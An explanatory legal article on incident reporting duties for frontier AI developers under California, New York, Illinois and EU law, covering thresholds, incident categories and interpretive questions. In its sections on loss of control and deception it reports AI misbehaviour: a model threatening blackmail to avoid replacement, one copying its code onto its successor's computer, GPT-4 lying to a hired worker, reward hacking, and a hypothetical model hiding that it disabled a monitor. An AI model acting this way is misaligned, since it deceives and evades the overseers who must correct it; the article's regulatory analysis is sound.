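# Critical safety incident reporting duties for frontier AI developers

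## Who must report, and under which laws

An incident reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a public authority when a certain kind of event happens. Airlines, drug makers and nuclear plant operators have had such duties for decades, but they are new for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The European Union's AI Act has imposed one since August 2025, and California has imposed one since January 2026. New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027.

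Lawmakers wanted the duty because developers know things about their models that governments do not. Developers hold the test results and logs, and they run their models internally, often for months before release, without leaving a public trace. If a model began to deceive the engineers who monitor it, the first evidence would be on the company's own servers, and officials would learn of it only if someone there told them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, gives much the same reason in its opening findings. According to the findings, large developers already publish safety documents voluntarily, but not all of them report consistently or sufficiently, and the state needs prompt notice of incidents to respond to them.

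### From the California report to SB 53

The California law began with Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a broader bill on frontier AI. That September he asked three scholars to lead a study of what the state should do instead: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The study came out on 17 June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) endorsed no particular bill but argued that the public and the government suffered from "information deficits" about AI models. Their eight principles included adverse event reporting, the practice of collecting reports of harm once a product is in use, because "even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent 100% of substantial, adverse outcomes". They also thought existing regulators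 could act on many of the reports, so a reporting system might not need new AI-specific powers.

SB 53 adopted adverse event reporting in a much narrower form. The report focused on harms that appear as models spread through society. The bill instead requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident, all tied to death, injury, catastrophe or a model deceiving its own developer. But SB 53 applies earlier than adverse event reporting usually does, because it also covers incidents during internal use.

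Some of the narrowing happened late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators that September, described the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations and listed the concessions its backers had made to calm the opposition. They had raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits, and limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually result in harm. The last change received less attention than the dollar figures, but it determines whether many of the hard cases must be reported. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless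 amended. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers. The amendment, set out in full in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article with text that closely follows California's law, with many definitions matching word for word. Illinois then used the same template for SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three states therefore use the same test of which developers are covered, with small differences.

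### The test in the three states

Whether a developer must report depends first on the computing power used to train its model. In these laws, a foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each sustained 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold.

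A developer must count the computing power used in the first large training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. A company that uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has used 1.1 × 10^26 in total and therefore has a frontier model, though neither stage alone would have crossed the threshold.

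A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. California and New York count the computing power a developer intends to use as well as what it has already used, so a company can become a frontier developer on the day it starts a large training run, before it has anything to release.

A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controller with it. Revenue from any business counts, so a small AI laboratory in a group with enough revenue is a large frontier developer as soon as it becomes a frontier developer.

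In all three states, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. Every frontier developer must also publish a basic transparency report with each new model, and none may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A start-up with $80 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations must file the same incident report as OpenAI, although only large developers face a civil penalty for failing to file.

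Large developers carry further duties:

- They must publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and must comply with it.
- They must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- In New York and Illinois they must register with the state and pay a share of the regulator's costs.
- In Illinois they must hire an independent auditor every year.

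These duties relate to incidents indirectly. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the quarterly summaries give officials some information about internal use even when there is no reportable incident.

New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. Neither limit is likely to matter much to a company that sells its models nationwide. Illinois's registration duty has a similar geographic limit, but California's act has no such limit.

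The computing threshold is crude, and Bommasani and colleagues had warned that thresholds are "often imperfect but necessary". A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is, so California and Illinois only encourage its developer to report incidents. If training methods become more efficient, more such models will appear. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year and send recommendations to the Legislature, with the first due by 1 January 2027. It collected public comments until 1 June 2026. The department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation who was covered, but legislators removed that power.

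### The test in the European Union

The AI Act uses a lower threshold and gives officials more discretion. It regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, a category close to foundation models, but under Article 55 only providers of models with systemic risk, the most capable class, must report serious incidents.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument.

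The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It weighs criteria in an annex to the Act, including the model's size, training data, benchmark scores and reach. The reach criterion is presumed to be met when the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

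None of these reporting duties depends on a developer's revenue. A developer whose only model was trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would presumptively owe incident reports under the EU AI Act but not under California law. The state laws can apply earlier, from the start of a training run, whereas the AI Act ties a provider's duties to placing a model on the EU market. That makes it harder to say whether the Act covers incidents in purely internal use.

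### When each duty begins

| Law | Signed | Incident duty begins | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce it from 2 August 2026 | The AI Office, a body within the European Commission |
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); the Attorney General enforces |
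| New York, RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; amended version 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General enforces |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS), with the Attorney General |

The New York dates come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). As an exception to the European row, providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

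Under the Illinois law, the duty to report incidents begins on 1 January 2027, a year before the first audits. The act's last section makes the whole act effective on that date, and only the framework and the audit have a later date. Published accounts disagree on the timing. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) gave 1 January 2028 as the date on which the whole law takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gave 1 January 2027 as the general date, but one of its sentences lists incident reporting among the duties that begin in 2028. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, also has most provisions starting in 2027.

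Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on Monday, 6 July, at a ceremony that WTTW News covered. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as 7 July.

### Which companies are covered

No public authority has had to publish a list of frontier developers so far. The computing power behind most models is a trade secret, and SB 53 does not require transparency reports to disclose it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the best early attempt at a count, identified two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large.

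That count was probably too low even then. The revenue test includes affiliates, and Elon Musk controls both xAI and the rocket company SpaceX, which takes in billions of dollars a year, so xAI also appears to be a large frontier developer under the statute's wording. The count left out the other leading companies because they had not published their figures, which is weak evidence that their revenue was below the threshold.

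By the summer, politicians and reporters were treating Anthropic as covered. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* named it and OpenAI among the companies the Illinois law binds, and the Illinois Senate Democrats described the law's targets as developers of models "such as ChatGPT and Claude". Neither description is based on a disclosed training figure. Still, Anthropic backed the Illinois bill, as OpenAI did, and sent representatives to the signing. Google, whose Gemini models compete with both companies' products, is very probably covered too.

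The list of signatories to the EU's Code of Practice is a clue to which developers must report in Europe. Providers can use this voluntary code, published in July 2025, to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which applies solely to providers of models with systemic risk.

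Better information should come in 2027, when New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large frontier developers that have registered. Frontier developers with less revenue will appear on neither list, so the companies most likely to be unaware of their duty will also be the hardest for others to identify.

### Models that outsiders have modified

Some developers release their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and train it further. For example, a company might release a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a stranger might then remove its safeguards with a fine-tuning run of 10^20 operations.

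The altered model still appears to be a frontier model, because the count of computing power includes the original training run. The stranger who altered it is probably not a frontier developer, at least in California and New York, where the definition depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". On that reading, the stranger does not have to report. Illinois left those words out of its definition, so someone who modifies a model there has a somewhat weaker defence, especially if they add a lot of training to a model already near the threshold.

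It is less clear whether the original company must report. It must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", but none of the three acts specifies whether a copy altered by somebody else is still "its" model. The arguments for a duty are that the company did nearly all the training, and that the definition of catastrophic risk expressly covers risks from a developer's decision to deploy, which includes releasing a model for others to modify. The argument against is that the company has no logs from a stranger's computer and may never learn that the copy exists. A cautious company would report any such incident it heard about.

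Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, anyone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25 operations, far beyond what ordinary fine-tuning takes.

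## Which events count under the state laws

A covered developer must report an event only if it is a critical safety incident. The California Legislature gave that term four categories, and New York and Illinois adopted the same four:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.
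3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category covers an event that has harmed nobody. The list has no catch-all clause, so an event that fits none of the four categories is not reportable. According to California officials, the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was not reportable for this reason.

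### What makes a risk catastrophic

Two of the categories depend on the term "catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material, and if the way a developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model could contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

Deaths and serious injuries count together toward the threshold of more than 50 people, so an incident with 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet it, but one with exactly 50 deaths and no serious injuries would not. Property damage has a separate threshold, so an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither.

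The model must also do one of three things in the incident:

- give expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or its user.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained this choice in its September 2025 analysis. Governor Newsom's expert group had advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The committee reasoned that each item on the list used to require expert knowledge. A search engine might direct someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person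 through making a new pathogen.

The same reasoning lies behind the first of three exclusions. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. A model that repeats a page of a chemistry textbook therefore creates no catastrophic risk. A model that assembles a working protocol from 200 published papers is a harder case. The developer could argue that the exclusion applies because every fact in the protocol is public. But the protocol itself may exist nowhere else, and the committee's pathogen example suggests that legislators were worried about this kind of assembly.

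The second exclusion covers lawful federal government activity, such as a military cyber operation. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Under a separate provision in each act, a loss in the value of equity does not count as property damage. If a model's attack destroys $200 million worth of a listed company's systems and the company's market value falls by $5 billion, only the $200 million counts. Property includes intangible property, so stolen funds and destroyed data very probably count. It is less clear whether sales lost while systems are down count, because a sale that never happened is not obviously property. This uncertainty matters for cyberattacks, where downtime can make up much of the cost.

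The second item on the list covers only conduct with "no meaningful human oversight", so it excludes harm caused by a criminal gang that uses a model as a tool and directs it at each step, even if the damage reaches $5 billion. The definition also compares the model's conduct with human crimes without specifying a state of mind. Murder requires more than causing a death, so a developer would have to decide what intention to attribute to a hypothetical human who did what the model did.

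### Stolen or altered weights

The weights category covers both outsiders and insiders, such as a foreign intelligence service that copies the weights or an employee who opens or changes them without permission. Copying is the most serious of these in the long run because the developer cannot get the copy back, but the theft is reportable as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

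None of the acts defines "results in". In ordinary legal usage, the phrase requires at least that the injury would not have happened without the theft, and courts usually exclude very remote consequences. Suppose thieves sell a model's weights, and eight months later a buyer uses the model to plan an attack that injures one person. The link between the theft and the injury is strong if only this model was good enough for the task, and weak if another would have worked equally well. Even when the link is strong, the developer may never learn of it, because the model was running on someone else's computers.

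A minor injury is enough for the weights category, which requires only "bodily injury", whereas catastrophic risk requires "serious injury". The text also does not require the model to have played any part in causing the injury. If a burglar breaks a guard's wrist while stealing a hard drive of weights, the theft is arguably a critical safety incident, but it is not one if a spy takes the same weights over the internet without injuring anyone.

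The theft of a model that cost $2 billion to train almost certainly does not count as a billion-dollar loss of property under the catastrophic-harm category. The definition of catastrophic risk requires the model to do something, and here a human thief did everything. The developer also still has its own copy.

### Harm from a catastrophic risk

The acts leave it unclear whether this category needs the full 50-person or billion-dollar harm.

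On the strict reading, a catastrophic risk has materialized only when harm has occurred on the scale given in its definition, because the risk is defined as a risk of harm on that scale. This reading gives the numbers in the definition a purpose. It also fits the rest of the list, where smaller harms are reportable if they come through compromised weights or loss of control, and any other harm must reach the defined scale. It is also consistent with how some courts resolve doubts about a penalty, which is in favour of whoever would have to pay it.

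On the looser reading, a risk materializes when the danger it describes comes about, even if the damage stops short of the worst case. For example, a model might give someone expert help with a nerve agent, which the person then releases in a building where 300 people work. The foreseeable risk was that more than 50 of them would die, but good ventilation limits the deaths to 12. Most people would agree that the risk had materialized, just as a flood risk materializes when the river floods, even if some of the houses at risk stay dry. The category's wording also supports this reading, because it refers to "harm" without specifying an amount.

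The committee's analysis gives the looser reading some support. It described the reporting system as a way to identify and reduce potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes", and its example of a critical incident was a developer's discovery that its model had helped develop a bioweapon. Such a weapon fits none of the other three categories, so the committee cannot have thought that 51 victims were necessary. But the example goes beyond the act's wording on any reading, because the category requires harm and a stored weapon has not harmed anyone.

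California's act also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws. That instruction helps anyone arguing for the looser reading in a California court.

The strict reading still fits the definition better, and a developer that relied on it would have a reasonable defence. But few lawyers would advise relying on it after 12 deaths, because filing a short report costs far less than defending a lawsuit for not filing one.

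Under either reading, the literal text also excludes a disaster that nobody could have foreseen, because a catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable. This gap is probably small in practice. The California Legislature's opening findings list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the dangers, so a developer would struggle to argue that any of those was unforeseeable.

### Loss of control

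The acts do not define loss of control. On a narrow view, it means that a model escapes, for example by copying itself to other computers or by continuing to run after its operators try to shut it down. A wider view includes any case in which a model does harm and no human is in a position to stop it.

The committee's discussion leaned towards the wide view, describing loss of control as a model causing harm while no human directly controls it. Its examples ranged from a program that learned to drive in circles collecting points in a boat-racing game instead of winning the race, to a model in an experiment that inserted its own code into the computer meant for its replacement. The boat program pursued the goal its designers had given it in a way they had not expected, but it did not escape from anything.

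It is also unclear whose control matters. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model evading its developer or its user, but the loss-of-control category doesn't specify whose control must be lost. Suppose a warehouse company uses an agent built on a frontier model to drive its forklifts. If the agent ignores a stop command and breaks a worker's leg, the warehouse has lost control of it, although the developer was never operating it. The category's wording easily covers that case. If the agent obeys every command but misjudges a distance and hits the worker, the accident would be reportable only under the wide view.

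Even a wide reading of "loss of control" should not cover every fatal error by a model, such as a chatbot's wrong answer about a drug dose. If it did, the term would mean no more than "malfunction", a word the legislators could have used. A court would probably look for something more, such as an instruction or safeguard that failed to stop the model.

Property damage does not count in the loss-of-control category. If an agent escaped its developer's control and destroyed $400 million worth of other companies' data without injuring anyone, the incident would not be reportable as a loss of control.

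### Deceiving the developer

The deception category needs no victim, but it has several conditions, and an event has to meet all of them.

A model's deception counts only if it deceives its developer, not a customer or a stranger. This excludes one of the best-known early examples, which the committee cited as a sign of what models could do. Testers had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, try to hire a worker online to solve a puzzle designed to block bots, and it told the worker it was a person with impaired vision.

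The model must also use the deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that openly refuses to stop is not deceptive, and one that exaggerates its test results to please an engineer is probably not subverting any control. An attempt seems to be enough, since the wording does not require success.

A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers and outside researchers regularly test whether a model will deceive them, and much of the published evidence comes from such tests. In one that the committee described, researchers told an Anthropic model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model indicated that it would blackmail him. If results like that were reportable, developers would have a reason to run fewer tests. But the exclusion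 does not cover all testing. A test of a model's hacking skill is not designed to elicit deception of its developer, so the exclusion would not apply if the model hid its activity from the company's monitors during that test.

Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Law firm summaries can blur this condition. For example, Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the category as deceptive behaviour that "materially increases catastrophic risk", which would require the deception itself to raise the risk. Suppose a model deletes a log entry during a trivial coding job to conceal that it switched off a monitor. The deletion itself puts nobody in greater danger, but it shows that the model is able and inclined to hide its actions from its overseers. Under the wording of the acts, such evidence of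 a greater risk than the developer had assumed can be enough.

How much the risk must increase is a matter of judgement. A developer that had put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 might raise its estimate to 1 in 1,000 after finding the deleted entry. That is a tenfold increase, but the chance is still only 0.1 per cent. Companies could disagree in good faith about whether such a change is material. The developer makes this judgement first, using logs that only it holds.

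### The test applied to invented cases

The cases below are invented. In each one, assume that the developer is covered and that nothing has happened beyond what the table describes.

| Event | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights; no injuries | No | Theft of weights needs a death or bodily injury |
| The same theft; a buyer uses the model in an attack that injures one person | Yes, if the injury results from the theft | One bodily injury is enough |
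| A model acting alone carries out a cyberattack that destroys $900 million of property | No on the strict reading; arguable on the looser one | Below $1 billion, and no injuries |
| The same attack destroys $1.1 billion of property | Yes | Above $1 billion, and a cyberattack without human oversight |
| Human hackers direct the model throughout the $1.1 billion attack | No | The humans supply meaningful oversight |
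| The attack costs $1.1 billion, of which $300 million is a fall in share prices | No on the strict reading | Only $800 million counts |
| A model gives expert help with a chemical weapon that kills exactly 50 people | No on the strict reading | The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| A forklift agent ignores a stop command and breaks one worker's leg | Yes | Loss of control that causes bodily injury |
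| During ordinary work, a model falsifies logs to hide that it switched off a monitor | Yes, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Deception needs no harm |

The categories depend first on what the model or the intruder did, and only then on how much damage followed. On the strict reading, a broken leg in a warehouse is therefore reportable even though a chemical attack that kills 50 people is not.

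It can also take weeks to tell whether an event meets a dollar threshold, because nobody knows the cost of a cyberattack on the day it happens. An estimate of $700 million in the first week can grow to $1.2 billion by the sixth as more victims come forward, so an event can become a critical safety incident long after the developer first learned of it. The losses also fall on other companies, which have no duty under these acts to report them to the developer.

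### How the harm requirement entered California's law

SB 53 did not always work this way. Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt the bill as a transparency measure in July 2025, shortly after the governor's expert group reported, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* recounted that month. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out the bill's definitions for a hearing on 16 July. They differ from the final ones in almost every element:

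| Element | Text of July 2025 | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any unauthorized access, modification or removal | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Any, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
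| Scale of a catastrophe | More than 100 people, or more than $1 billion | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Cyberattacks | Carrying out an attack or assisting in one | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |
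| What counts as one event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |

Under the July text, a developer would have had to report every theft of its model weights within 15 days, even if no one was hurt. It would also have had to report an escaped model that destroyed $400 million of data, and any model deception outside a test designed to provoke it, even if the developer thought the deception was harmless.

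The final wording replaces "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" from the July version with "a single incident." If a model stole $2 million from each of 600 companies over three months, the July wording would have treated the thefts as one course of conduct and counted the full $1.2 billion. Under the final wording, a developer can argue that these were 600 incidents, each far below the threshold.

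In September, the committee recorded the harm requirement as one of the concessions to opponents, who included two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. The committee did not defend the requirement on principle. But another change widened the definition by lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 between the two versions.

One argument for the harm requirement is that an injury is visible, so a company knows when its duty has begun and a prosecutor can prove it. Another is that large companies face frequent attempted intrusions, and an emergency office that received a report on every minor one might overlook the serious ones.

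However, thefts of frontier model weights are major but rare, so an office could easily handle the reports. The developer is often the only party that knows of the theft, and a warning is much less useful once someone has been hurt. The committee's stated aim was to catch potential harms before they grow into catastrophes, and the July text serves that aim better than the text the committee was analysing.

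Part of the wider definition survives in California's whistleblower chapter, which the same act added to the Labor Code. According to AGORA's copy of the act, the chapter's weights category also covers "damage to, or loss of, property", and the chapter applies to foundation models generally, including those below the computing threshold. A theft of weights that costs its victim $10 million but injures nobody is therefore a critical safety incident under the whistleblower chapter but not under the reporting chapter. The practical effect is limited because the wider definition helps to determine which employees the chapter protects (those whose job includes managing the risk of such incidents) but does not require the company to report anything.

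### New York's first text

New York's legislature took a different approach in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025. That version, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required reports of "safety incidents". One kind was a known case of "critical harm", defined as death or serious injury to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. The other kind needed no harm. It covered four types of event:

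- a frontier model autonomously doing something other than at a user's request;
- theft, malicious use, accidental release, unauthorized access or escape of a model's weights;
- critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of a frontier model.

An event of one of these types was reportable if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The first RAISE text therefore filtered events by the risk they revealed, whereas the final version of SB 53 filters most events by the harm they cause. Under the New York text, the theft of a model capable of expert help with a bioweapon would almost certainly have been reportable on the day the developer discovered it, while the theft of a model with no dangerous abilities might not have been. The test relied more on the developer's judgement than a harm test does, and it would have led to disputes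 about what counts as evidence.

One defence of this breadth was that each report took little effort. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentator's close reading of the bill, called it mainly a transparency bill and described the disclosure as writing "two sentences" about an incident. The bill required only the date, the reasons the event qualified and a short plain statement.

Governor Hochul wanted California's text instead. According to City & State (2025), which covers New York politics, she opened negotiations with a proposal almost identical to SB 53. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if she could not replace it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). In the compromise she reached with the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, lawmakers kept several of their own provisions, but not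 their definition of a reportable event. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* noted that the resulting uniformity could ease compliance for companies subject to several states' laws.

New York adopted a harm requirement that California's legislators had accepted to ease opposition to a different bill. Only the deception category remains from the risk-based approach in the first RAISE text, and the wording of its requirement, "materially increased catastrophic risk", came from SB 53.

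### The three final texts compared

The four categories in SB 53, New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's act now match word for word, apart from punctuation. So does the definition of catastrophic risk, including its three exclusions and the rule on equity. From 1 January 2027, an event reportable in one of these states should be reportable in all three, as long as each act applies to the developer and the model.

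The differences are in the surrounding provisions, and a few of them could affect borderline events. New York's act preserves a large developer's right to assert that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for harm from a critical safety incident. A developer could use that provision to argue that an injury did not "result" from stolen weights because a criminal used them to cause it. This is a weak reason not to report, because the definition does not require the theft to be the only cause of the injury.

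New York also lets its new AI office consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office cannot change the definition of a critical safety incident, but it may be able to require information about events outside it. Neither California's act nor Illinois's gives its emergency agency a similar power.

California's act must be construed liberally, an instruction missing from New York's text and from the operative sections of the Illinois act. California's act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so an incident during secret government work might go unreported in California even if it met the definition. Each state's courts will interpret the shared words separately, so a California ruling on the meaning of "materialization" would not bind courts in New York or Illinois.

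## Which events count under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also defines a reportable event by the harm it causes, but it has no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
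- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. The provider must also report the relevant information, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. A single death is enough to make an incident serious, however it came about, whereas the American acts count a single death only if it results from compromised weights or a loss of control.

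### A definition for systems and a duty for models

An AI model is the trained network. An AI system is a product that contains one or more models, along with an interface, instructions and often other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs GPT models. Article 3(49) refers only to incidents and malfunctions of systems, but Article 55 puts the reporting duty on providers of models, who may have had no part in building the system that failed.

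The definition of a serious incident leaves it unclear whether a developer has to report a malfunction in a system that another company built on its model. For example, a software company might license a model and use it to build a hospital triage tool. If the tool rates a stroke patient as low risk, the doctors wait, and the patient dies, the system that malfunctioned is the tool, which the model's developer does not provide.

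The European Commission addressed the mismatch in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They count as serious any incident or malfunctioning of a general-purpose model that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms in Article 3(49). In effect, the AI Office reads "model" where the definition has "system". The guidelines do not bind the EU's courts, but a court would have good reason to agree. If providers had to report only failures of their own systems, a developer that only licenses its model to others would never have anything to report.

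The words "directly or indirectly" cover the model's role in the patient's harm, since the model produced a wrong assessment, the tool displayed it and the doctors relied on it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which interprets the same definition for a different reporting duty, gives a similar example of a system that misreads a medical image, leading a physician to make the wrong diagnosis. Under the draft, an incident causes a harm if, without the incident, the harm would not have occurred in its concrete form, or probably would not have.

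This test has some of the same effect as the American exclusion for publicly available information. If a poisoner followed a model's instructions but would otherwise have found the same ones with a search engine, the death would probably have happened anyway, so the model did not cause it.

A model's developer can rarely prove causation alone. In the triage case, the hospital has the patient's records, while the developer has at most a log of its model's inputs and outputs. The Code of Practice therefore sets a lower standard, requiring companies that sign it to report if they establish a causal link or "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that there is one. Once the software company tells the developer that the low rating came from its model, the developer should report without waiting for a medical inquiry. Signatories also recognise in the Code that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing,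 which removes one reason to delay.

The draft guidance limits indirect causation to cases in which people use a system for its intended purpose or in reasonably foreseeable misuse. That limit is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single intended purpose. But a provider could not easily call hacking or weapons work unforeseeable, because the Code lists offensive cyber capabilities and capabilities relevant to chemical and biological weapons among the sources of systemic risk that signatories must consider.

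### What the Code of Practice makes reportable

The incident rules are in Commitment 9 of the Code's chapter for models with systemic risk, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A signatory must report if the involvement of its model, directly or indirectly, led to any of the following:

- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the removal of model weights;
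- a death;
- serious harm to physical or mental health, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The deadline for the initial report ranges from two days to 15, depending on the type of event.

Everything on this list except the cybersecurity breach comes from Article 3(49). A breach counts even if it harms no one and causes no other damage. The Code's glossary defines the exfiltration of weights as an unauthorised actor or the model itself accessing the weights or transferring them out of secure storage. The category therefore covers both a foreign intelligence service copying the weights and a model sending its own weights to an outside server. The July 2025 text of California's bill had a similar rule.

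The AI Act's support for this addition is less certain. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail for any term that Article 3 defines, and Article 3's definition of "serious incident" does not mention cybersecurity. A company could argue that a theft of weights that harmed nobody is not a serious incident, whatever Commitment 9 includes.

According to the Commission's guidelines, however, the reporting duty covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure, because such breaches may affect the provider's other Article 55 duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to protect the model against intruders. This explains why the AI Office would want to know about a theft, but it does not show that Article 3(49) includes one. A company that has signed the Code would still find it hard to stay silent, because it has specifically committed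 to reporting such breaches. A company that hasn't signed has a better argument for not reporting, but it would have to defend that argument against the AI Office, which supervises it.

The Code and the guidelines also differ on cyberattacks against other companies. The guidelines refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which most naturally means attacks on the provider. The Code covers any serious breach that resulted from the involvement of the provider's model. If a customer's AI agent hacks into a bank, the Code's wording fits better, although an attack that does enough damage would also count as serious harm to property.

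Near misses are not reportable on their own. The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have occurred but did not. If a serious incident later occurs, the provider's report must include any patterns in earlier near misses that can reasonably be connected to the incident.

### Providers that have not signed

The Act itself imposes the reporting duty, so the duty applies even to providers that reject the Code. The Code's incident commitments apply to xAI as fully as to OpenAI, because they are in the one chapter that xAI signed.

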